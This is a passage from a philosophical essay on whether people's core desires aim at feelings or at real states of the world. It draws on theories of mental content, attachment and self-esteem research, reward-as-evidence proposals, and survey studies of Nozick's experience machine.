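G. E. Moore made a similar point in *Principia Ethica* (1903), using the example of wanting a glass of port. The thought of drinking the port may please you now, and that pleasure may help produce your desire, but you still desire the port itself. You might also want the pleasure of drinking it, but that would be a further desire, and to have it you would need some idea of the pleasure to come.

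The pleasure of thinking about an option now can differ a great deal from the pleasure a person expects it to bring later. Maya may expect a week of cooking and laundry to exhaust her, and she may know that Tom is bad at saying thank you. She could reasonably predict that she will enjoy the week less than she would a week at the beach, and that she won't feel especially happy at the end of it. The thought of Tom well again can still be the one that pleases her most now.

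In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers describes a process that may explain why people confuse wanting an outcome with wanting the pleasure it would bring. When someone imagines an outcome, the brain responds with pleasure or displeasure and attaches that response to the image, so the outcome itself seems pleasant or unpleasant. If Maya notices that Tom's recovery seems pleasant, she could easily describe this as looking forward to being pleased.

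The argument for hedonism starts from the valence people feel while choosing, which does not by itself show that their goal is to feel good later. An experience-directed command would fill that gap, because "more of this" is about future experience. A felt quality includes no such command, and on Carruthers's account the future event that matters to Maya can simply be Tom's recovery.

People who always choose by valence could even choose a life that will feel worse later. For example, Anna might turn down a life in which Ben deceives her, even though she would feel more loved in it, because the thought of the deception repels her now.

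## What a desire is about

The thought of Ben deceiving her can repel Anna only if her mind distinguishes his love from his smile. Yet everything she knows about him reached her as light, sound and touch, and a good enough actor could produce the same sensations without loving her. If her brain has only ever responded to these sensory patterns, it may seem that she has only ever wanted the patterns, or the feelings they cause.

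It doesn't seem that way to Anna. In *The Intentional Structure of Emotions*, Drummond follows the philosopher Edmund Husserl in separating bodily feelings, such as tight neck muscles, from feelings directed at something. Someone walking through a strange city at night may feel vaguely uneasy, then notice a man behind her and become afraid of him. Drummond thinks bodily feelings turn our attention back to whatever caused them. If so, Anna's warmth draws her attention to Ben, and she experiences him as loving.

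That describes her experience, but whether her brain state is really about Ben depends on what makes any brain state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers have mostly debated that question using the example of a frog.

### The frog and the fly

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Some signal in its visual system triggers the tongue, and that signal could mean *small dark moving thing*, *fly* or *food*. If it means *small dark moving thing*, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. The *problem of distal content* is to explain why the signal is about the object in front of the frog rather than something closer, such as the image on its retina.

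Anna's case is similar. If Ben loved her, his love would cause his smile, and the smile would cause a pattern of light on her retina. An inborn smile detector could be about any of the three.

The main accounts of what a desire is about all rely on biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), these theories usually take a thing's function to be what evolution or a similar process selected it to do. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and a brain state's function can likewise be to indicate something even when it is wrong.

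Fred Dretske saw a difficulty with this in 1986. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, and so down into low-oxygen mud, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. This counts as a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they worked correctly. Giving the bacteria a second detector, for light, wouldn't settle the question, because the internal state that both detectors trigger could then mean *magnetic north or dim light*.

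Dretske's solution appeals to learning. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson illustrates it with a kangaroo rat that can recognize a rattlesnake by sight or sound and can learn to do so by smell. Because the rat can always learn new cues, its state is about the snake, which stays the same, rather than any fixed list of sights, sounds and smells.

Anna has learned to see love in a remembered birthday and a tone of voice, and with another partner she would learn other signs. Dretske's argument therefore gives some reason to think that her concept is about love and not about a list of signs. A warm feeling doesn't seem to be enough for her to add something to the list, because the diary makes her stop counting Ben's smile as a sign of love, however much she used to enjoy it. If it were enough, the warm feeling might be what the signs have in common.

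Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the signal. Frogs have their tongue-darting mechanism because it fed their ancestors, and it fed them only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means *frog food*, and a frog that swallows a pellet is mistaken. By the same reasoning, an infant's response to a smile was useful because smiling adults usually took care of infants. The detector's signal would then mean something like *this person will look after me*, and Ben's smile would make the detector misfire.

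Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show an odd consequence of Millikan's theory. The kimu were color-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski thought it obviously means *red*, since the kimu might never have seen a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts the result. Her theory likewise counts infants as detecting a protector even if all they notice is a smile.

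Karen Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wanted. She argues that a perceptual state is about whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes can't respond to nutrition, so the signal means *small dark moving thing*. The system evolved to respond to the image on the retina only as a means of responding to the object, so the signal is about the object rather than the image. On this theory, an infant who sees Ben's practiced smile correctly perceives that someone is smiling.

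Schulte (2018) argued in *Perceiving the World Outside* that Neander hadn't solved the problem. One of his examples, as Garson reports, is an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads that need potassium evolve to catch only the red insects. The potassium causes the redness and the redness causes the toad's response, so Neander's theory seems to allow that the toad sees potassium. If affection causes smiles, the theory would also allow that an infant sees affection.

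Schulte's own solution relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which produce the same perception from very different sensory input. A tennis ball flying toward you looks about the same size throughout, though its image on your retina grows. The only simple cause that all those images share is the ball. If more than one simple cause remains, Schulte chooses the most immediate, so the toad sees red and the infant sees a smile. Garson objects that the preference for simple causes is ad hoc and that Dretske's appeal to learning solves the same problem without it. Schulte has since defended his view in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

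On all of these theories, the smile detector is about something outside the infant, either a smile or a person who will care for it, and not about a feeling. So Sotala cannot conclude that people pursue feelings just because their brains respond to sensory patterns. Neander's and Schulte's theories do raise a different possibility, that what Anna wants is to be smiled at. But their theories cover only perception, and thoughts that use concepts can be about things that did not cause them, such as tomorrow.

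A desire also differs from a detector because it aims to bring something about, and David Papineau's theory starts from this difference. He holds that a desire has the biological purpose of producing a certain effect, and that the desire is about that effect. On his view, the purpose can come from evolution or from learning during a person's life. For Anna, the two sources give different answers. If evolution gave people the capacity to want love because care kept their ancestors alive, her desire is about being cared for. If her desire grew because her evenings with Ben rewarded it, it is about whatever rewarded her, which can't have been his love because she never had it.

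The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists desires that could not have got their content in either way, such as John's wish to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia. Papineau could reply that people build new desires out of concepts that already have content. The same reply would apply to Anna, who could have learned what love is from people who did love her and then wanted it from Ben.

### The thermostat and the pill

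William Powers argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that organisms act to keep their perceptions at preferred levels. A driver in a gusty crosswind keeps moving the wheel so that the car's position in the lane, as she sees it, hardly changes. To find out what a system controls, Powers proposed disturbing something and watching whether the system cancels the disturbance.

A thermostat is the simplest case. Suppose an unheated room would be at 10 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20, and the heating adds 9 degrees for every degree by which the reading falls short. The reading *p* settles where

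$$p = 10 + 9(20 - p)$$

which gives 19 degrees. Now put a candle under the sensor, so that it reads 5 degrees too high. The reading settles at 19.5, but the room cools to 14.5. The thermostat has kept its reading almost steady and let the room go cold. A cold night would not have revealed this, because an accurate thermostat protects the reading and the room together.

On Powers's test, then, the thermostat controls its reading. The test shows what a system keeps steady but not what the reading means, so it doesn't show that people really want their own readings. The manufacturer installed the sensor to measure the room's temperature, so the reading is wrong when the candle heats the sensor. It couldn't be wrong in this way if it were only about itself.

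In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued instead that to desire something for its own sake is for the brain to treat representations of it as a reward, in the sense used in learning theory. If Anna wants Ben to love her, then perceiving or thinking that he does tends to produce the signal that drives reward learning. On this account, pleasure and the urge to act are normal effects of desire, not desire itself, and an ordinary thermostat has no desires because it doesn't learn from reward. Some philosophers find this too strict, since they can imagine a creature that wants things but has lost the ability to learn.

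Suppose someone offers Anna a pill that would make her feel loved for the rest of her life, however people treated her, and she turns it down. A thermostat can't distinguish a warm room from a candle held near its sensor, so Powers has to say what else Anna controls. He believed that people have many levels of control systems, in which higher systems set targets for lower ones. Perhaps one of Anna's higher systems maintains her perception that she knows where she stands with people, and the pill would disturb it. A second pill could then fix that perception too. If she refuses both, Powers can say that she is controlling what she imagines now, which is a future in which she is fooled. That may be correct, but the explanation now depends on what her perception represents.

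Schroeder's theory deals with the refusal more directly. When Anna considers the pill, she represents a future in which she feels loved and nobody loves her. If her brain treats Ben's loving her as a reward, that future doesn't contain the reward. If she took the pill and came to believe that he loved her, she would get the reward signal, but her desire would remain unsatisfied. However, the theory also allows for someone whose brain treats feeling loved as the reward, and that person would have reason to take the pill. The theory also assumes that Anna's brain represents Ben's love. If the representation meant only *smile*, she would desire smiles. Schroeder's theory explains what makes a representation a desire, but it needs something like Dretske's or Millikan's theory to explain what the representation is about.

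### Being near the mother or feeling secure

Psychologists have had a similar argument about what infants seek from their parents. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, modeled attachment on control systems like the thermostat. In *Attachment* (1969), he proposed that crying, following and clinging belong to a system whose *set-goal* is closeness to the caregiver. If the caregiver goes too far away, the infant cries or follows until they are close again. The infant tolerates less distance when it is tired, ill or frightened. Bowlby thought the system evolved because it protected infants from predators, but an infant can want its mother near without knowing about predators.

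Alan Sroufe and Everett Waters objected in *Attachment as an Organizational Construct* (1977) that no particular distance from the mother seems to be a child's goal. The same child may play happily across the room from her one day and cling to her the next. Older children seek much less contact than babies do, and often need only a glance or a word, but they are no less attached. Sroufe and Waters proposed that the goal is *felt security*. A strange room, a fever or an irritable mother can each make a child feel less secure, and the child does whatever usually restores the feeling.

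Waters (1978) found support for part of this. He observed 50 infants at 12 and 18 months in Mary Ainsworth's *Strange Situation*, in which the mother twice leaves the room and returns. How often an infant looked at or touched its mother at 12 months barely predicted how often it did so at 18 months. But when observers classified each infant's overall pattern of behavior, 48 of the 50 fell into the same category both times. An infant that crawled to its mother at 12 months might smile at her from across the room at 18 months. Such behavior seems to serve a goal that a child can reach in several ways, and that goal probably isn't physical closeness.

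James Sorce and Robert Emde (1981) kept the distance the same and varied the mother's attention. They put 15-month-olds in a room with their mothers and had some of the mothers read a newspaper. These mothers' infants explored less and seemed to enjoy themselves less, so having their mothers nearby was evidently not enough.

That result is evidence against distance as the goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is a feeling, because a mother behind a newspaper really is less available. Bowlby later put more weight on *availability*, meaning that the caregiver is within reach and will respond. In *Separation* (1973) he distinguished between being safe, which is a fact about the world, and feeling secure, which may not match that fact. Availability explains most of what felt security explains. For example, a sick child needs more help, so it checks more often that help is there.

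Studies of security blankets come closer to separating felt security from availability. Richard Passman and Paul Weisberg (1975) studied young children in an unfamiliar playroom, each with their mother, their blanket, a favorite toy or nothing familiar. Children who were attached to their blankets played and explored about as much with the blanket as other children did with their mothers. A blanket can't protect anyone, so in a mildly strange place the feeling seems to have been enough. But Passman found the following year that the blanket no longer worked as well as the mother in a more stressful situation. Defenders of felt security can say that the blanket produced too little of the feeling, while defenders of availability can say that the children now needed someone who could help.

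One pattern of behavior may even count against felt security. When their mothers return, infants whom Ainsworth classified as *avoidant* turn away and look calm. Sroufe and Waters measured heart rates and found that these infants were still agitated well into the reunion. Mary Main suggested in 1981 that the mothers of such infants tend to dislike close contact, and that turning away lets the infant stay near a mother who might reject it if it clung. If she is right, the infants are giving up comfort to keep their mothers close. But they may instead be avoiding the worse feeling of being pushed away, and they are too young to explain their behavior.

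The evidence therefore favors Sroufe and Waters over Bowlby's original proposal, but it doesn't favor felt security over the caregiver's availability. Infants may not distinguish the two. Harlow's monkeys had no way to discover that a cloth mother couldn't protect them, and a one-year-old is not much better able to judge whether a caregiver can.

### Self-esteem as a gauge

Mark Leary thinks the many adults who say they want to feel good about themselves are wrong about the purpose of self-esteem. His *sociometer theory* treats self-esteem as a gauge of how far other people accept us. A driver who refuels when the fuel gauge is low wants to keep the car running. In the same way, Leary argued, people who seem to be protecting their self-esteem are usually trying to avoid rejection, and they don't seek self-esteem for its own sake.

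In an experiment published by Leary and colleagues in 1995, groups of five strangers wrote essays about themselves, read each other's, and named the people they would like to work with. The researchers then told each participant whether they would work with the group or alone. Some participants believed the assignment depended on the others' preferences, and some believed it was random. Being assigned to work alone lowered people's opinion of themselves only if they thought the group had rejected them. Feelings about being alone can't explain this result, because people who thought they had been assigned to work alone at random were just as alone.

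People may not know how much other people's opinions affect their self-esteem. In a 2003 study, Leary and colleagues recruited some participants who insisted that other people's opinions had no effect on how they felt about themselves. Approval and disapproval from strangers affected these participants about as much as they affected the others.

Self-esteem is an imperfect gauge of acceptance. Leary and colleagues found in 2001 that being dominant raises self-esteem separately from being accepted. Two 2009 reviews of experiments disagree about whether rejection lowers self-esteem. Ginette Blackhart and colleagues combined 192 studies and concluded that rejected people had no lower self-esteem than people in neutral conditions, although accepted people had higher self-esteem. Jonathan Gerber and Ladd Wheeler concluded that rejection does lower it. The reviews disagree partly about what counts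 as a neutral condition.

Even if self-esteem gauged acceptance perfectly, Leary's claim about motivation would remain unproven. If self-esteem evolved to track acceptance, that is its function, but the frog example shows how hard it is to infer what an animal is after from a function. Psychologists Jennifer Crocker and Lora Park argued in 2004 that people do pursue self-esteem, even at the expense of their relationships. For example, people get defensive when a friend points out a mistake, although someone who wanted only to be accepted would have reason to listen.

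Brad Bushman, Scott Moeller and Crocker (2011) asked students how much they wanted various pleasant things. The students rated boosts to their self-esteem, such as praise or a good grade, above a favorite food, sex, a paycheck or seeing a best friend. In a second study, the researchers told students who had taken a test of intellectual ability that they could wait ten minutes to have it rescored by a method that usually gave higher marks. Those who valued self-esteem most were more likely to wait. The new method couldn't make anyone cleverer, so these students seem to have wanted the boost to their self-esteem for itself. But some may have thought the new method was fairer, and praise and good grades are also signs of acceptance. The studies therefore count against the claim that nobody seeks self-esteem for itself, but don't refute it.

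The same person may want a feeling for its own sake at one time and for what it indicates about the world at another. Someone who has had a terrible week might ask a friend to say something nice, knowing that the friend will exaggerate. She wants to feel better and doesn't much care whether the compliment is accurate. She would care a great deal if she were deciding whether to marry the friend.

### Feelings as evidence about values

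Leary treats a feeling as evidence about how other people see us. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that felt reward is also evidence about what we value. They point to remarks like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it," in which the speaker describes a mistaken belief about her own values. If people can correct such mistakes, they need evidence, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that reward provides it.

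One example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. You try some and enjoy them, so you conclude that escamoles are good. Someone tells you that they are ant larvae, and your disgust lowers your estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells you that they are very healthy. You already value health, so your estimate rises again without any new feeling. Finally, you reflect that eating insects disgusts people whether or not it conflicts with anything they care about, so you discount your disgust.

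The last step follows the ordinary logic of evidence. Suppose you start by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that escamoles conflict with your values. If you would feel disgust 80 percent of the time when there is a conflict and 20 percent when there isn't, feeling disgusted raises the chance to 80 percent. But if an automatic aversion to insects would make you feel disgust 90 percent of the time in both cases, the chance stays at 50 percent.

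Paul de Font-Reaulx has a similar theory in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). He notes that in learning theory, reward both updates an agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to maximize. In people, he argues, different things play these two roles. A signal from the retina updates your estimate of how far away a chair is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. Reward signals likewise update an estimate of what he calls *basic value*. Someone who sets off her own reward signal with a drug has produced misleading evidence, much like an optical illusion, and she can disregard it once she knows where it came from.

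On these proposals, Anna learns two things from her feelings. Feeling loved is evidence that Ben loves her, though the diary shows that this feeling misled her. Her enjoyment of feeling loved and her horror at the diary are both evidence about what she values.

When a reader asked whether our values are the feelings or the things that trigger them, Wentworth replied in the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that, loosely speaking, they are the things, and "definitely not the feelings themselves." Lorell was more cautious. In a comment, he objected to the 2024 post's statement that the reward signal is clearly not itself our values, and suggested saying instead that "intuitively we do not value reward for its own sake". His version is better because the proposal assumes this distinction without proving it. Reward could be evidence that a person values a feeling, as it probably is for a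 hot bath.

One commenter objected that if he tries a food and doesn't like it, he has learned something about the food, not about his values. Another said that he sincerely values helping sick friends, yet feels only annoyance at the thought of shopping for one of them. That would be a problem for the method in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, which is to look for what feels "yummy" when you imagine it. Wentworth could answer that the commenter should imagine his friend fed and recovering, as Maya did with Tom, rather than the supermarket.

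De Font-Reaulx describes how the learning can fail. If healthy eating has basic value for someone but her reward signal responds to sugar, more experience won't bring her estimates closer to the truth. His theory also fits awkwardly with the idea of a core value. On his view, every motivational state tracks the same quantity, so nothing has final or instrumental value in the usual sense. Anna would want Ben's love because she estimates it has a lot of basic value. He says basic value need not correspond to anything in the world, just as a man can devote his life to holiness even if holiness doesn't exist.

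In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell face the same question about what the evidence is evidence of. They compare values to a computer-generated object on a television screen. The object exists nowhere else, but viewers can still learn about it and predict what it will look like next. They say a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values is the most compact way to describe her reward signals. If half the screen turned blue, viewers would blame the television rather than conclude that half the object had turned blue. They argue that a drug rush is a similar fault in the reward signals.

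A commenter pointed out that some people describe a drug as something they love, not as something that interferes with their reward system. Nothing behind the screen can settle which description is right. Another commenter noted that the salt-starved rats could be said either to have disliked salt and then come to value it, or to have valued a healthy balance all along. The reply was that the more compact description is correct. That rule gives an answer for the rats, but it has trouble with Anna, because for ten years "she values Ben's love" and "she values feeling loved" describe her rewards equally compactly.

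### Is there always an answer?

There may be no single right answer about what the frog's signal means. The paper *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposed solutions to this kind of problem is convincing, then offers its own. The disagreement may persist because people want different things from an answer. A scientist studying how frogs see has good reason to say that the signal means *small dark moving thing*, and a biologist explaining why frogs snap at all has good reason to say *food*. Nothing the frog does requires us to choose, because if it can't tell a fly from a pellet and can't find out, it has no way to want one rather than the other.

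An adult can find out what her desire is about. Anna has separate concepts of Ben's love, his smile and her own feelings, and she can discover that she had one without the others. If she would give up the smile and the warm feeling on learning that they were fake, in many situations and not just in one bad mood, that is good evidence that her wish was about his love. When she was a baby, the wish could have been as vague as the frog's signal, then become more precise as she learned that people sometimes pretend.

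Some adult wishes probably never become that precise. A man who wants respect may never have met or imagined a case in which people only pretended to respect him. If he did meet one, his reaction might reveal what he had wanted all along, or he might be making up his mind for the first time. He would probably feel that he had discovered something either way, so we can't use that feeling to tell which had happened.

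This uncertainty doesn't favor the felt-state view. If there is no fact about whether the man wants respect or the feeling of it, it isn't true that he wants the feeling. So each core value with no definite object is a counterexample to the felt-state view. Such values don't support the world-directed view either, but that view can still be true if other values, perhaps including Anna's, are definitely about the world.

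## Choosing between a good feeling and a real condition

Anna can tell Ben's love apart from the feeling of being loved, so she could in principle choose between them. Philosophers usually discuss this choice through a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. *The Experience Machine* (1974) imagines a device that could give people any experience they liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. In Nozick's 1989 version, you plug in for life, being loved is one of the experiences on offer, and you forget that you made the choice. Friendly aliens provide machines for everyone else, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

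Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought they wanted to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in touch with a reality that people didn't make.

### Two conclusions from one machine

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel better than a person's real life.
2. Someone who wanted only good feelings would therefore plug in, if she understood the offer and believed it.
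3. Most people who understand and believe the offer would refuse.
4. So most people want something besides good feelings.
5. The best explanation of why so many people want contact with reality for its own sake is that such contact is good for them.
6. So good feelings are not the only thing that is good for a person.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what people want. They threaten the felt-state view as much as motivational hedonism, because the machine could make someone feel safe or competent as easily as it could give her pleasure. Steps 5 and 6 are about what is good for people, which is what philosophers have mostly used the story to argue about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument needs something like step 5 because most people can value something that nobody has to value. Most people value wealth, for example, but there is nothing wrong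 with someone who doesn't.

The number of people who refuse matters a good deal to step 5, which is meant to explain a widespread preference. It matters less to the felt-state view, because even one person would be a counterexample if she refused because she wanted real friends.

### What people say when the offer changes

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers reports that he gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students and most refused to plug in. Many gave reasons the story was supposed to rule out. About a third of those who refused doubted the machine would work as promised or rejected some other part of the story. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

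Felipe De Brigard suspected that people simply prefer to keep the life they have, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. In 2010 he published a study that reversed the scenario. Students read that they had spent their lives so far inside a machine and could now unplug. Some learned nothing about their real life, some learned that they were in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

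This design is also open to bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris must now pick one for good, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that someone could value reality and still think Boris would give up too much pleasure for it. He rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy.

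In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill that produces good feelings. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reported two new online surveys. One used a tidier version of Nozick's offer. The other added that all the participant's family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

| What people read | Chose reality, or refused the pill |
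|---|---|
| Nozick's story (79 students) | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described (24 students) | 54% |
| Already in a machine, real life in prison (24 students) | 13% |
| Already in a machine, real life in Monaco (24 students) | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine much more enjoyable (77 students) | 45% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy (81 people online) | 90% |
| Tidier version of Nozick's story (140 people online) | 58% |
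| The same, with family and friends in their own machines (101 people online) | 32% |
| Hindriks and Douven's machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven's pill | 47% |

The percentages for De Brigard's study come from The Chronicle of Higher Education, and those for the pill study from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The 13 percent figure applies only to the prison version of the reversed story, though it is sometimes reported as the result for the reversed story in general.

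The large majority that Nozick expected depends on how the story is told. The share choosing reality fell between Nozick's story and the first Boris story, and Weijers attributes about 16 percentage points of that fall to removing distractions, 12 to deciding for a stranger and 12 to the even split in Boris's past. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, returned to the reversed story and suggested that aversion to risk, as well as status quo bias, may put people off the machine. Still, a third or more of the participants chose reality in most versions where the machine would feel much better.

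Status quo bias weakens Nozick's argument more than it supports the felt-state view. Half of De Brigard's students turned down a real and probably more enjoyable life in Monaco, which should have tempted anyone choosing by future feelings. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that these students would lose everyone they knew by unplugging. If that was why they stayed, they were attached to particular people. That would be odd, since they had just learned that those people were part of a program, but perhaps some of them hadn't fully taken that in.

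The two online surveys test the attachment more directly. In both, the machine supplied improved copies of the participant's favorite people, so anyone who wanted only the feeling of being with family could get it by plugging in, wherever the real family was. But refusals fell from 58 percent in the first survey to 32 percent in the second, where everyone else had already plugged in. Many who refused in the first survey may have wanted their actual relatives, while people in the second may have settled for the copies because they couldn't have their relatives either way. A defender of the felt-state view can correctly reply that real life would be lonelier once the real family had left, but the machine already offered better feelings before then. Learning that everyone else had plugged in may also have made the machine seem less strange.

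The pill result supports the felt-state view less than it seems to. A pill that lifts someone's mood doesn't change her friendships or her work, so a person who wants real friends gives up little by taking it, though her feelings would no longer fit her situation. Even so, almost half of the participants refused it.

Rowland's 90 percent has a different weakness. He gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Also, anyone who thinks reality *might* matter should choose it when they lose nothing by doing so. The result therefore doesn't measure how much people care about reality, but it does suggest that few participants were sure that feelings are all that matters.

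The surveys also asked different questions. De Brigard asked students what they would want, but Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris or the participant personally, which is a question about well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 survey by K. Inglis at a Chinese university, which asked whether a future with every sentient being on a heroin-like pleasure machine would be a good one. Only 5.3 percent said yes, but the question is closer to a moral one than to either of Nozick's.

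Whether a study is about well-being or about what people want affects which answers count as mistakes. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers are not immune to the biases that affect other people's answers. Some of them also ignored the rules of the story, and one answer was that a girlfriend would be sad. That answer is an error in a study of well-being, because the story tells people to set aside their effect on others. But it may be the most informative answer in a study of what people want because, taken at face value, someone turned down a lifetime of better feelings because he didn't want his girlfriend to be unhappy.

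### Choosing what you think will make you less happy

Nobody has ever had to decide whether to enter an experience machine, so people's answers about one may reveal little about how they make ordinary choices. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about jobs, rent and trips home. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

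People chose the option they expected to make them less happy 17 percent of the time. Carelessness would have produced mismatches in both directions about equally, but these went mostly one way. Among the Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness, 23 percent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the one with more money, and 1 percent did the reverse. When the choice was between following an interest and a more practical career, 35 percent expected to be happier following the interest but chose the career. When it was between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent chose the one they expected to make them less happy.

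To explain the mismatches, the researchers had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Once the students' own happiness was taken into account, the four that best predicted their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Happiness was still by far the best predictor. It accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices by itself, and adding all eleven other aspects raised that to only 41 percent.

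Some of the gap between choice and predicted happiness arose because the same people answered both questions. When separate groups answered them, the average gap shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. All the choices were also hypothetical. But the study counters one defense of the felt-state view, that people who give up good feelings have misjudged how they will feel, because these participants chose against their own predictions.

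The students' choices are weaker evidence for the world-directed view. A sense of purpose is at least partly a feeling, so a student who gives up happiness for purpose may be trading one feeling for another. That would be a problem for a hedonist but not for Sotala, who lists several feelings. Students could want control and status as facts or as feelings. Of the four goals, a family's happiness is most clearly an external condition, though a student might want it for the relief of not worrying about them.

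In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favored it more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Money is usually a means to something else, so this doesn't show what they ultimately wanted. Other psychologists have suggested that people give too much weight to things they can count when they make decisions, and some of these students may have made that mistake.

### Does the thought of deception just feel bad?

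A defender of the felt-state view can explain every refusal the same way. When Anna imagines the machine, she pictures herself deceived, and the picture upsets her. She refuses in order to stop feeling upset, and the years of bliss she is giving up motivate her less because they are far in the future.

Nozick anticipated the objection that people refuse to plug in because the decision itself would distress them. He asked what a few moments of distress could matter against a lifetime of bliss, and why anyone would feel distress at all if plugging in were the best decision. The first question is easy to answer, since people put off going to the dentist to avoid a few bad moments. The second is much harder to answer on the felt-state view.

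Joseph Butler's argument against hedonism explains why. He observed that eating is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. Likewise, a last-minute goal delights fans who wanted that team to win, but not a passer-by. In such cases the pleasure depends on an earlier desire for something other than pleasure. Nozick describes a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work, whose partner has secret affairs and whose children detest him. The man enjoys what he takes to be his children's love, and Nozick says of such things that "he takes pleasure in them because he thinks they are that way."

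Distress often works the same way. If Anna had only wanted to feel loved, learning that the feeling rested on a deception should bother her about as much as learning that her headache pill was a placebo. It bothers her far more, and the natural explanation is that she wanted Ben to love her. If so, the felt-state reply explains her refusal by a distress she would not feel unless she wanted something besides a feeling.

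Butler's argument doesn't cover every pleasure, since a hot bath can be pleasant to someone who had no wish for one. The argument also doesn't prove that the earlier desire is basic. A woman might start following a football team because caring about the results makes her Saturdays more fun. She has to want the team to win to enjoy its wins, but she may have cultivated that desire for the enjoyment.

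The machine helps with this second difficulty. If Anna wanted Ben's love only as a way to feel loved, she should stop wanting it once she understands that the machine can give her the feeling without it. If she still wants his love, she doesn't want it merely as a means to that feeling. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that even a preference for reality comes from a motivational system built around pleasure. He may be right about where the preference comes from, but, as with Garson's reinforcement hedonism, it could still be a preference for reality.

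The defender's best remaining reply is that the distress is a habit. Deceptions usually end in discovery and humiliation, so the thought of one could upset Anna by association, even if she had no desire for the truth. This may well be partly true. People were readier to recommend the machine to a stranger than to accept it themselves, as you would expect if distress had held some of them back. But 45 percent still chose reality for Boris. A better test would calm people before they decided. If distress is all that keeps them out of the machine, they would then plug in.

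### Was it bad for the deceived man?

In 1994 Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him, but they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than the life of a man with the same experiences and a family that really loved him.

If the businessman wanted to be loved, he didn't get what he wanted. The main theories of well-being disagree about whether that was bad *for him*. For comparison, suppose Maya had moved abroad while Tom was still ill and lost touch with him. He recovered ten years later, as she had hoped, but she never heard about it.

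| What is good for a person | The deceived businessman | Maya, who never hears that Tom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: pleasure and the absence of pain | He did as well as if it had all been true | Gains nothing |
| Desire satisfaction: getting what she wants, whether or not she knows it | He missed much of what would have been good for him | Is better off |
| Getting what she wants and experiencing it | He missed much of what would have been good for him | Gains nothing |

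The third theory also requires that a benefit enter the person's experience. Unlike hedonism, with which it is easily confused, it treats experience as necessary for a benefit but not sufficient. Many people would consider its answers right in both cases. The businessman missed out because nobody loved him, and Maya gains nothing because the good news never reaches her.

A hedonist can question the judgment about the businessman. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that when people compare a real life with an illusory one, their judgment is partly moral, since only the real life does anything for the rest of the world. Readers of Kagan's story may also be reacting to how badly the family behaves.

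The experience machine is also a problem for desire satisfaction theories, which imply that the minority who want to plug in would be better off doing so. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the usual assumption that Nozick's story is a problem only for hedonists. Nozick himself thought that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters.

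None of these theories settles what people's core values are about. A hedonist about well-being can consistently say that the businessman had an excellent life but never got what he cared about most, because people can want things other than their own good. Maya wanted Tom to recover for his sake. If she never learns that he recovered, his recovery may do her no good, but it is still what she wanted.

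Suppose she could choose in advance between two futures. In one, Tom recovers and she never finds out. In the other, he dies and she receives a forged letter saying he is well. On the hedonist's theory, the second future would be better for her, but she could accept that theory and still choose his recovery.

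## Caring about other people and being cared for

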